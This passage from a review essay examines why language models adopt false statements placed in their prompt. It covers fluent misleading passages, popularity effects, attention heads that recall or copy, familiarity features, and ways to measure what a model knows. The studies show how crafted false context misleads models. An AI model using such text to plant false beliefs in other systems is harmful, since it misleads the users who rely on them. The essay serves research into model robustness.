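Apart from familiarity, the quality of the false text may have the strongest effect on how easily a model is steered. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the claim. All 31 models then gave the false answer more often, with a median increase of 19 points. The increase was greatest in some of the models that had resisted the bare sentence best. Qwen3-Base-8B, for instance, gave the false answer 97% of the time, up from 39%. With the passages, the Ministral-3 Instruct models gave the false answer least often, but still 71–76% of the time. Coherence may not account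 for the whole increase, because the passages may also repeat the false answer, and repetition had a strong effect even without fluent prose.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found the same contrast in eight earlier models, including GPT-4. They asked each model a question and had it write out the background to its answer. They then produced two kinds of text that contradicted the answer. The first kind was the model's own background with the answer swapped for another name. In one example, the altered text made London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, but ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The second kind was a new passage, written by ChatGPT, that supported a different answer. Given two such passages and nothing else, the models kept their original answer in only 2–16% of cases.

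The prompt told the models to answer from the evidence, so these figures partly measure how well they followed instructions. But the models had the same instruction when they rejected the swapped names, so the instruction can't explain the contrast. It does help explain why Longpre and colleagues found early on that models keep answering from memory, while later studies found that they accept almost anything. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, where the remaining text may still point to the true answer.

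The effect of popularity reappeared when Xie and colleagues showed a model both its own account supporting its answer and a passage contradicting that answer. GPT-4 kept its original answer in more than 60% of cases overall and in about 80% for the most popular subjects. The researchers suggest that models hold stronger beliefs about subjects they have seen more often. GPT-4 may also have written fuller or more convincing accounts of popular subjects, in which case some of its resistance came from those accounts.

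### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata uses this contrast to divide the field's experiments into three situations, or *regimes*. In the first, a model reads one document without a reminder of what it knows, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the context contains the model's own answer and a conflicting document, and familiarity matters most. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use, and that instruction matters most.

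To test the second situation, Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions, mostly about facts such as who directed a film or wrote a book, split into three equal groups by Wikipedia page views. Each model answered a question, then read that a new source disagreed, followed by a false sentence and the same question again. The table shows how often each model switched to the false answer.

| Model | Least popular third | Most popular third |
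| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |

Four of the five models show a clear difference. Claude and GPT-5.5 still abandoned their answers about the most popular subjects more than two-thirds of the time. The paper's results give GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 71%, but its discussion section applies the model's 95% figure to them.

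The pattern held only when the conversation contained the model's own earlier reply. When the prompt instead told the models what they had said before, the three commercial models followed the false sentence at least 91% of the time at every level of popularity.

This is weaker evidence for the stricter form of the hypothesis, which covers only answers the model initially got right. When given no text, the five models answered 40–62% of the questions correctly, and the main analysis doesn't separate correct first answers from wrong ones. The least popular group probably contains many wrong guesses, which a model can drop without losing any knowledge.

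In the third situation, Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini then followed the false sentence only 6–12% of the time. All three followed it more often on the least popular subjects (12%) than on the most popular (0–3%), but each group had only about 34 questions, so 12% is four answers. The evidence is firmer for the two open models. Llama followed the false sentence on 56% of the least popular subjects and 27% of the most popular, and DeepSeek on 76% and 39%.

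### Facts with more than one remembered answer

Jeripity Venkata also distinguishes two properties of a model's knowledge. *Strength* is how often the model encountered a fact in training, and *uniqueness* is how consistently the training text gave the same answer. The name of a country's prime minister has high strength but low uniqueness, because the text also contains the names of many former prime ministers. For the name of a forgotten film's director, the reverse may be true.

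The paper estimates strength from page views and uniqueness from how rarely people edited the subject's Wikidata entry. The two measures were uncorrelated across the 450 subjects. Strength predicted which answers the models would keep, and uniqueness did not improve the prediction.

Marjanović and colleagues found that edits were the better predictor. The difference may come from the questions, since a film's director doesn't change and edits to the film's entry therefore mostly reflect how active its editors were. Jeripity Venkata also counted edits to the whole entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. The failure to find an effect of uniqueness is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

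Marjanović and colleagues also tested Mistral and Qwen2, each with 7 billion parameters, and found that both, like Llama-2, switched to the answer in the text more often for unchanging facts than for changeable ones. Mistral switched for 71% of the unchanging facts and 52% of the changeable ones, and Qwen2 for 61% and 45%. These results complicate the idea that models are easier to steer where their knowledge is shaky. The researchers also measured how much each model's answers varied in meaning when they asked it the same question repeatedly. For Llama-2, this variation had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far a text shifted the answer.

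The edit counts show that a fact has had several recorded versions, but not that the model has learned them. Pan and colleagues tested this directly with facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of their 32 models gave all the documented answers to only 52% of the questions, and usually gave just one to the rest. Marjanović and colleagues also found that, before the models read a text, they gave its answer a lower probability when the fact was changeable or disputed. Those texts may have had less effect simply because their answers started with a lower probability. Half of the texts about unchanging and changeable facts were accurate, so a model that resisted a text was sometimes failing to adopt a correction.

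### Unfamiliar statements about something else

A similar-sounding result concerns how familiar the inserted text is, rather than how familiar the subject is. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They inserted 100 other statements before each one. Some came from well-known fiction, such as a sentence placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The model then had to decide whether the original statement, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither.

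The invented names were more disruptive than the fictional ones. They led the median model to reject 51–53% of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 17–27% for the fictional names. For word meanings, the figures were 49–67% and 29–34%. The difference was smaller for medicines.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that a model will more readily accept a false claim about Norminsk than about Surat. Dies and colleagues instead asked about Surat and changed the text around the question. None of the inserted sentences made a competing claim about Surat, so a model that changed its answer wasn't adopting one from the text. Because "neither true nor false" also counted as a rejection, the model may have been treating the question as part of a text about invented things.

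One part of the study comes closer to the hypothesis. In 15 of the 21 models, the statements rejected included a recognisable group of statements about rare or obscure things, such as ptomaine and nard. But this part was exploratory, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, suggested the groupings.

### Leading models in 2026

Of the studies covering leading commercial models released in 2026, only Jeripity Venkata's breaks down deference to false text by how well known the facts are. There seems to be no published test of this kind for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Other recent work shows that false text can mislead models about even well-known facts, but not whether they are more easily misled about obscure ones.

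*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, selected from 150 mostly by requiring every model to answer correctly at least 80% of the time. Each model was shown an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models chose the article's answer more often than not, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted it most often. Across these questions and two older sets, the models pointed out the conflict with what they knew in only about a third of their responses. They were much better at rejecting the openly absurd claims in one of the older sets, so the plausibility of the falsehood mattered even when the models knew the truth. The study deliberately excluded unfamiliar facts.

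*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with false rules about school and undergraduate science, mathematics and history. Each prompt contained several worked examples that followed the false rule, along with hints that the rule was, for example, somebody's personal theory, and then asked for the real answer. Excluding responses that matched neither answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. The worked examples accounted for most of the effect. Without them, Qwen3 base models gave the real answer about 30 percentage points more often. The largest of those models did slightly worse than the smallest, whereas larger models had generally done better on capitals. Knowing a subject well may protect a model less against a false method than against a false fact.

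*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did vary how familiar the subject was, but it measured reading accuracy. The study took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made matching versions with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same kinds of questions about both. All nine were less accurate on the invented versions when the question required reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B also scored 7 points lower on the invented versions when the document stated the answer outright. The models' wrong answers were seldom the real facts that had been replaced, so they weren't simply answering from memory. On an unfamiliar subject, a model can therefore fail to give the answer in a text because it has misread the text, and a test of deference could wrongly count that as resistance.

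## What happens inside the model when memory and context disagree?

A short calculation shows why a model that knows little about a subject might be easier to steer. Suppose a reader follows the rules of probability and finds a document that favours a false answer 20 to 1. This means that such a document would be 20 times as likely to turn up if the answer were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of the false answer by 20:

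odds after reading = 20 × odds before reading

If the reader first gave the false answer a probability of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. If the reader first gave it 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%.

However, a reader who knows nothing may start with the false answer well below 50%. If a hundred answers seem equally plausible, the false one starts at 1%, just as it did for the well-informed reader, and the document again raises it to 17%. But the other 83% is spread over 99 answers with less than 1% each, so the false answer is by far the most likely. The well-informed reader still has nearly all of that 83% on the truth. A low initial probability for the false answer therefore isn't enough to resist the document unless the reader also strongly favors another answer.

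This gives a reason to expect thin knowledge to matter, but it doesn't prove that models compute this way. Consistent with this account, Jeripity Venkata found that when models had already given their own answers, the odds that they followed a false sentence fell by 31–40%, depending on the model, for each unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's popularity. But the statistical method assumes that the odds change by a constant factor, so it would produce one whatever the model was doing internally.

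A model's last step resembles the calculation. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between those tokens. Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 20. The model would behave like the reader in the example if a false text always added 3 to the false answer's logit and stored knowledge added more to the true answer's logit for more familiar subjects. Whether it does depends on how the model produces these two contributions.

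### How a stored fact reaches the answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A layer consists mainly of *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward block*, which works on one token at a time and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

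When a model processes the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", early attention heads combine the pieces of the title at its last token, "Men". Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers then add stored attributes of the film at that token, such as its director and genre. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt pick out the attribute needed to complete the sentence and move it to the position where the answer will appear.

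Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used *activation patching* to test the parts of this account that involve attention. They ran a Gemma 2 model on a prompt about something it didn't know, replaced some of its activations with those from a prompt about something it did know, and measured how far the output moved toward the known answer. The results matched the account for films, songs, cities and basketball players, in models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports a further step, in which the final layer lowered the score of the correct answer in models from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

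A false sentence in the prompt gives the model a second candidate answer. After "The capital of Poland is London", other attention heads can attend to "London" and copy it to the answer position, where it competes with "Warsaw".

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the point in the network where one candidate answer becomes clearly more probable than the other. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream after each layer into answer probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, a clear gap between the probabilities of the true and false capitals appeared only in the second half of the network. This evidence is observational, and the answer could be determined earlier in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

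### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Yu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible for each answer in their capitals experiment. Each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate how much each head directly raised the logits of the true and false capitals. They did this for 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the true capital and half with the false one. They called heads that consistently favoured the true capital *memory heads*, and heads that favoured the city in the prompt *in-context heads*, which later papers often call *context heads*.

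Later layers may cancel a head's direct contribution, so the researchers changed the output of individual heads to test their effect on the answer. When they multiplied one memory head's output by −0.7, which made it count against the true capital, the model gave the false capital in 86% of all prompts, up from 26%. True capitals fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising true capitals only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough when feed-forward blocks store the facts.

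Reversing the memory head also removed the effect of frequency, so the model gave the false capital about equally often for common and rare countries. Strengthening an in-context head instead left the frequency effect in place. This fits the idea that models resist false context on familiar subjects because recall contributes more, not because copying contributes less. But only 4% of answers were still correct after the reversal, which left little room for frequency to make a difference, so I would treat this as only a hint.

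The memory head doesn't seem to promote memorized answers in every subject. When Yu and colleagues translated its weights into vocabulary, they found mostly geographical terms. They then applied the same change to a set of facts from many fields, using prompts such as "Google developed the Apple A5 chip." The model gave fewer true answers, fewer false answers, and more that were neither.

### Heads that change roles

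Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can support the memorized answer after one text and the context's answer after another. They switched off individual heads in a Gemma model as it answered questions about capitals. The four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a bare false sentence are memory heads by the earlier definition. The researchers then switched off these four after a fluent passage supporting the false capital. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed, in percentage points.

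| Head switched off | False capital, bare sentence | True capital, bare sentence | False capital, fluent passage | True capital, fluent passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

After the fluent passage, removing either of the last two heads helped the true capital, so both had been promoting the false one.

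Li and colleagues think this happens because a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it. In a hypothetical example, a head moves whichever city goes with "Poland" to the answer position. After a bare false sentence, the activations at "Poland" might still mainly represent Warsaw. After a long passage about London as the Polish capital, they might represent London, so the same head would move London instead. This may be one reason why fluent passages mislead models that resist bare sentences, since the components that normally retrieve the stored fact could end up delivering the false one.

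The effects of heads also don't simply add up. After fluent passages, the model gave the true capital a probability of only 3%. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%. Switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. The idea of two fixed contributions, one from memory and one from the text, is therefore too simple, at least for fluent passages.

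Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the balance between memory and context without singling out individual attention heads. They compared a model's activations when a sentence made a false claim about the subject of the question with its activations when the same wrong answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence. They took the average difference as a direction and added or subtracted multiples of it while three small models answered questions.

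Moving activations toward the irrelevant case made the models more likely to recall the true answer, and moving them the other way made the models copy from the context. Restoring recall required a shift ten times as strong as inducing copying did, and it worked only at the tokens of the wrong answer. With the best settings on one question set, Gemma2-2B's share of true answers rose from almost zero to 66%, but OLMo-2-1B's reached only 25%. Copying may have been easier to induce partly because the prompt included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one. But Yu and colleagues also found copying easier to induce than recall, without giving that instruction.

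The models in these experiments could already produce the true answer, so the asymmetry is relevant to the stricter form of the familiarity hypothesis. A model can have a fact stored and still be easy to push into copying. But the direction Farahani and colleagues used reflects whether a sentence is relevant to the question, so it doesn't show the effect of familiarity.

Smaller components also influence whether a model follows its memory or the context. In 2025, Tighidet and colleagues found that *entropy neurons*, which affect how spread out a model's answer probabilities are, help to suppress copying from the context. Switching them off changed how models behaved when memory and context conflicted. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) warns that many features linked to the choice between memory and context are redundant. Stronger features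 activate them, so they correlate with the model's behaviour but do little to cause it.

### Signals that a name is known or unknown

A model might also represent whether it knows a subject, separately from any particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's activations down into a few active *features* from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

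Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest unknown-entity feature responded to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-entity features were also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strongly increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Increasing the unknown-entity feature also interfered with recall, and the heads that extract attributes attended less to the entity's name, even for known entities.

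In a 2025 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described how a model might decline to answer a question. They traced how features activate and inhibit one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Unfamiliar names activate it further, while features for known entities and known answers inhibit it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model therefore apologised and said it had no definite record of him, but it answered the same question about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

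These signals can also misfire. The model declined to name a paper by the less famous researcher Josh Batson, but credited the well-known Andrej Karpathy with a celebrated paper he didn't write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined this question too. Familiarity with Karpathy's name seems to have activated features that should signal that the model can recall the specific fact it needs.

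The interventions on Claude had to change the features by much more than their normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Whether models use these signals normally

Pushing a feature far beyond its usual values can change behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked for this in Ferrando and colleagues' features. Under strong steering, the share of unknown-entity questions that Gemma 2 2B declined rose from 33% to 79%, which reproduced the original effect. Setting the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

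They also swapped each feature's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving a known entity the value that the unknown-entity feature had for an unknown entity produced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined. Swapping the known-entity feature's values produced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

The model's activations at a name do contain information that helps it answer, but the known-entity feature alone doesn't carry it. In another test, Che and Li asked about the same things under common and rare names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the rare-name question recovered nearly the whole gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered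 none.

A broader measure of familiarity did better in one respect. Che and Li used the direction given by the average difference between a model's activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the values that unknown ones have along this direction reproduced 89% of the normal difference in declining between known and unknown entities. Removing those values from unknown entities eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. Familiarity can therefore affect whether a model declines, but how it does so differs between models.

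Other recent results are mixed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that moving activations along a familiarity direction could make a model decline more or less often, whereas random directions of the same size ruined its output. But in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones pushed the output away from refusal and toward making something up, so a model can represent a name as unfamiliar without using that information to decline. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was most likely to start repeating the country's name.

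### Does the same signal govern deference?

These experiments measured whether a model answers or declines when it has no document to read. To learn whether the same signals also control how readily a model defers to a document, researchers would have to change those signals while the model reads a false text. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The results so far suggest that an active unknown-entity signal could affect deference in two opposite ways. It could increase deference by reducing attention to the entity's name, which weakens the stored answer that competes with the text. It could also reduce deference by making the model more likely to say that it doesn't know. The net effect might depend on whether an answer in the text suppresses the "can't answer" features, which the work on Claude did not test.

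A model may defer to a text without using a familiarity signal. If it has learned little about Norlandia, its memory heads have little to retrieve, so it may give the answer copied from the text. The frequency effect disappeared when Yu and colleagues reversed the memory head, which fits this explanation slightly better than a separate signal but doesn't rule one out. If this explanation is right, a familiarity signal could still predict which answers a text will change, but altering the signal wouldn't protect those answers.

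There is also slight evidence that a familiar name can change how a model uses what it reads. In a small, informal experiment on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model read about a fictional disease outbreak and judged whether to begin public health action. It was more inclined to say yes when the suspected source was named Mary Mallon, the name of the historical cook nicknamed Typhoid Mary, than when the source had a similar name such as "Mary Mallan". The name made a bigger difference when the laboratory results in the text were positive than when they were negative. The experiment used one unusually distinctive name, and the text made no false claim about Mallon that the model could adopt.

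*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) is the closest test of a signal that affects deference, in this case the authority of a statement. The researchers told models either that grass is definitely purple or that there is an unverified rumour that it is. The models followed the confident version much more often. The researchers used statements that agreed with what the models knew to find directions in the activations that distinguish high from low authority. They then swapped the natural values along these directions between the two versions of each false statement.

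On average, a single exchange reproduced 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. Together, the two exchanges closed 68%, 56% and 30% of the gap between the versions, on a measure that would reach 200% if each exchange fully turned one version's behaviour into the other's. Random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to use this signal when they choose between memory and context, although it explains only part of the choice.

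Shih and colleagues also found that a direction learned from facts about states distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in questions about countries. But changing activations along that direction at any single layer barely affected which source the model followed. A familiarity signal could likewise be easy to read but have little effect.

Their method would also work for familiarity. A researcher could put the same kind of false sentence before questions about well-known and obscure entities, swap the familiarity signal's natural values between the two groups, and count how often the model adopts the falsehood. If familiar entities became easier to mislead and obscure ones harder, the signal would be part of the cause. If nothing changed even when the swap covered several layers, the more likely explanation would be that the model has less to recall about obscure entities.

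## Can a model's familiarity with a subject be measured?

To test the familiarity hypothesis, researchers have to rank subjects by how much a model learned about them. They can look up how popular a subject is, but they need the training text to count its mentions and the model's weights to read its activations. For most commercial models, they have only public statistics and the model's answers.

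### Public measures of popularity

The simplest measure is how often a name occurs in ordinary text, which Fouilhé and colleagues used for their 31 models. A word-frequency list counts strings of letters, so "Georgia" gets one figure for the country, the US state and every woman with that name. The list may also be a poor match for a developer's training text, which outsiders usually can't check.

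Wikipedia page views avoid the problem of shared names, because each article is about one subject. But they measure readers' interest, which can change after a model's training ends. Mozafari and colleagues therefore counted views only through the end of 2024, when the training text of their OLMo models ends. They give Greenland as an example of a subject whose popularity may have risen since.

Across the whole sample, the rank correlation between page views and mentions in the training text ranged from 0.69 for products to 0.83 for places. Within the most-mentioned group, the average correlation was 0.41, with 0.70 for places and 0.16 for works of art. Among the least-mentioned people and places, the correlation was about zero.

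*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity taken from 22 open models. The average rank correlation was 0.70, so page views are a reasonable guide to how familiar these models are with a subject, too.

Another public measure is the number of links an entity has in a knowledge graph. Du and colleagues used link counts from YAGO, and Wikidata records how many Wikipedia editions and sister sites have a page on each subject. In a pilot for *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Grzegorz Brzezinka found that these Wikidata counts and page views gave interchangeable results for 336 Polish entities. The counts are easy to obtain, but they probably have the same gaps as page views, since both depend on what Wikipedia's editors and readers care about.

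### Counting mentions in the training text

Researchers can count how often a subject appears in a model's training text instead of guessing how familiar the model is with it, but only for the few models whose developers publish that text. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large machines for a week to index the training text of the two OLMo models they used, before they could count mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products.

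The difficulty is deciding what counts as a mention. Chan and colleagues added up the counts for each country's names, such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. Removing an ambiguous name avoids inflating the count but misses real mentions.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured how large these errors can be. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and used software to link each mention in the text to a particular entity. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, and a later sentence may call the team "the team". The researchers had another model judge whether the passages that different search methods returned for 1,000 entities mentioned the right entity. When the methods returned many passages, a search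 for the exact official name was right 84% of the time. A search that ignored capital letters and included other names was right only 27% of the time, while linked mentions stayed above 97%.

Linking takes a lot of computation, however. Covering 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight powerful processors, and the OLMo text is about 2,000 times longer.

Gottesman and colleagues also compared several counts as predictors of whether a model would answer correctly. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and mentions of the subject alone. This agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found for Dante and Florence. The largest model correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7% of all the questions. It was also more likely to adopt a false answer from its prompt when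 the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together.

Even an accurate count of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data doesn't measure whether the model retained it. During training, one model forgot some facts it had encountered more than a thousand times and learned others it had encountered ten times or fewer. It also did better on common facts when the text named both entities instead of using words like "he" or "the 47th president".

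### Asking the model

If the training text is unavailable, a researcher can ask the model itself. Mozafari and colleagues did this in two ways. They asked the OLMo models to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and they also showed the models two entities at a time and asked which was more popular. They turned the second set of answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength *s* and assumes that entity *i* beats entity *j* with probability

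sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the number of mentions in the training text, averaged over the five types of entity.

| Measure | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Rating, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Rating, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
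| Comparison, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Comparison, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Comparisons by the larger model did best in every column. For obscure entities, their correlation with mentions was 0.31, which is three times that of page views but still weak. Comparing 400 entities of each type also took about 4.8 million prompts, and Mozafari and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of each would take 750 million.

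These questions were about popularity, and a model can recognise that someone is famous without knowing a given fact about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised Andrej Karpathy but did not know his papers. Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried this on models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The probability a model gave to "True" separated its wrong answers from its right ones with an average AUC of 0.70. The method worked better in larger models, so this figure, which comes from 2023 models, may understate what current ones can do.

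### The probability of an answer

Many models also output the probability of each word in an answer. These probabilities may reflect how familiar the model is with the subject, but they also depend on how many ways the answer can be phrased. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks less certain than it is. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a measure based on the probability of the exact wording had an AUC of 0.69.

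Models can also give a high probability to a famous wrong answer. Abdallah and colleagues gave the 22 models multiple-choice questions and varied how popular the wrong options were. On average, the models gave their chosen option a probability of 54–59%, whether it was obscure or famous. Yet they were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure option and 3% of the time when they chose a famous one. Most of this difference in accuracy comes from the test's design, which often made the wrong options more famous than the right one, but the models' probabilities did not reflect it.

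Abdallah and colleagues also tested five of the models by first asking questions without any options. They then repeated the questions with wrong options that were all more popular than the right answer, and the models chose correctly on only 52% of the questions they had previously got right. The probability of an answer therefore depends on which alternatives the model sees, as well as on what it knows.

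### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that knows a fact should give the same answer each time, while one that is guessing may give several. *Semantic entropy* measures this. The researcher asks a question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

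semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) · log₂ p(C)

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) uses the capital of Canada as an example. Suppose a model answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Half the answers mean Toronto, a quarter mean Montreal and a quarter mean Vancouver, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the model answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", the entropy is zero because all the answers mean the same thing.

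The entropy would also be zero if the model said "Toronto" every time. In a real case, a model answered "Orange" all nine times it was asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The team wore white, but orange is its usual colour, so the model may have made a sensible guess without knowing anything about that game. When Llama-3-8B answered wrongly on one set of questions, all ten of its responses were identical about 12% of the time.

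*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that the entropy measures only how much the model's possible answers differ from one another, not whether they are true. A model that has learned a common misconception will therefore look as if it knows the subject.

The method can also treat a model as unsure when its answers are all correct. Farquhar and colleagues found a model that dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the method put these two correct answers in different groups.

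Semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than the alternatives that Farquhar and colleagues tested, with an average AUC of 0.79. Li and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 with three slightly newer models. Training those models to vary their wording usually improved detection, because wrong answers then tended to disagree more with one another. The best AUC rose to 0.84.

Asking a question repeatedly in the same wording can't show whether a model lacks a fact or has failed to recall it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one, where it probably stored the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one, and that certainty was a poorer guide to correctness in instruction-tuned models. A model's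 stated confidence may not help either. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes overconfident false answers to a mismatch between the uncertainty a model expresses and the disagreement among its answers.

Agreement between a model's answers is also a poor guide to whether it recognises a name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, with questions about famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes. All four gave more consistent answers about the invented athletes than about the obscure real ones.

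### Estimating hidden training counts

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure its familiarity with a subject without relying only on its answers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a name had appeared in a model's training text without seeing the text.

For some kinds of question, a simple linear formula can approximate much of a model's computation. It takes the activations for a subject, such as Miles Davis, and produces the activations for the answer, "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues found that the formula worked better for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers had appeared together more often in training, with a correlation of 0.82. They then trained a program to use the formula's performance to estimate how often the answer's name had appeared in training.

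They trained this program on OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, another open model whose training text they could check. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

Some of the program's errors were very large. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the program estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. It did little better than guessing the average when it estimated how often a subject and its answer appeared together in OLMo's training text. That count is more useful for predicting what a model knows.

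### How a familiarity probe works

A familiarity probe skips the training text and looks for signs of recognition in the activations. The researcher starts with entities that the model should know and others that it should not. For each one, the model reads a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", and the researcher records its activations at the last token, before it answers. These form a long list of numbers, *h*. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each number and a constant *b*, so that

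probability that the entity is familiar = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

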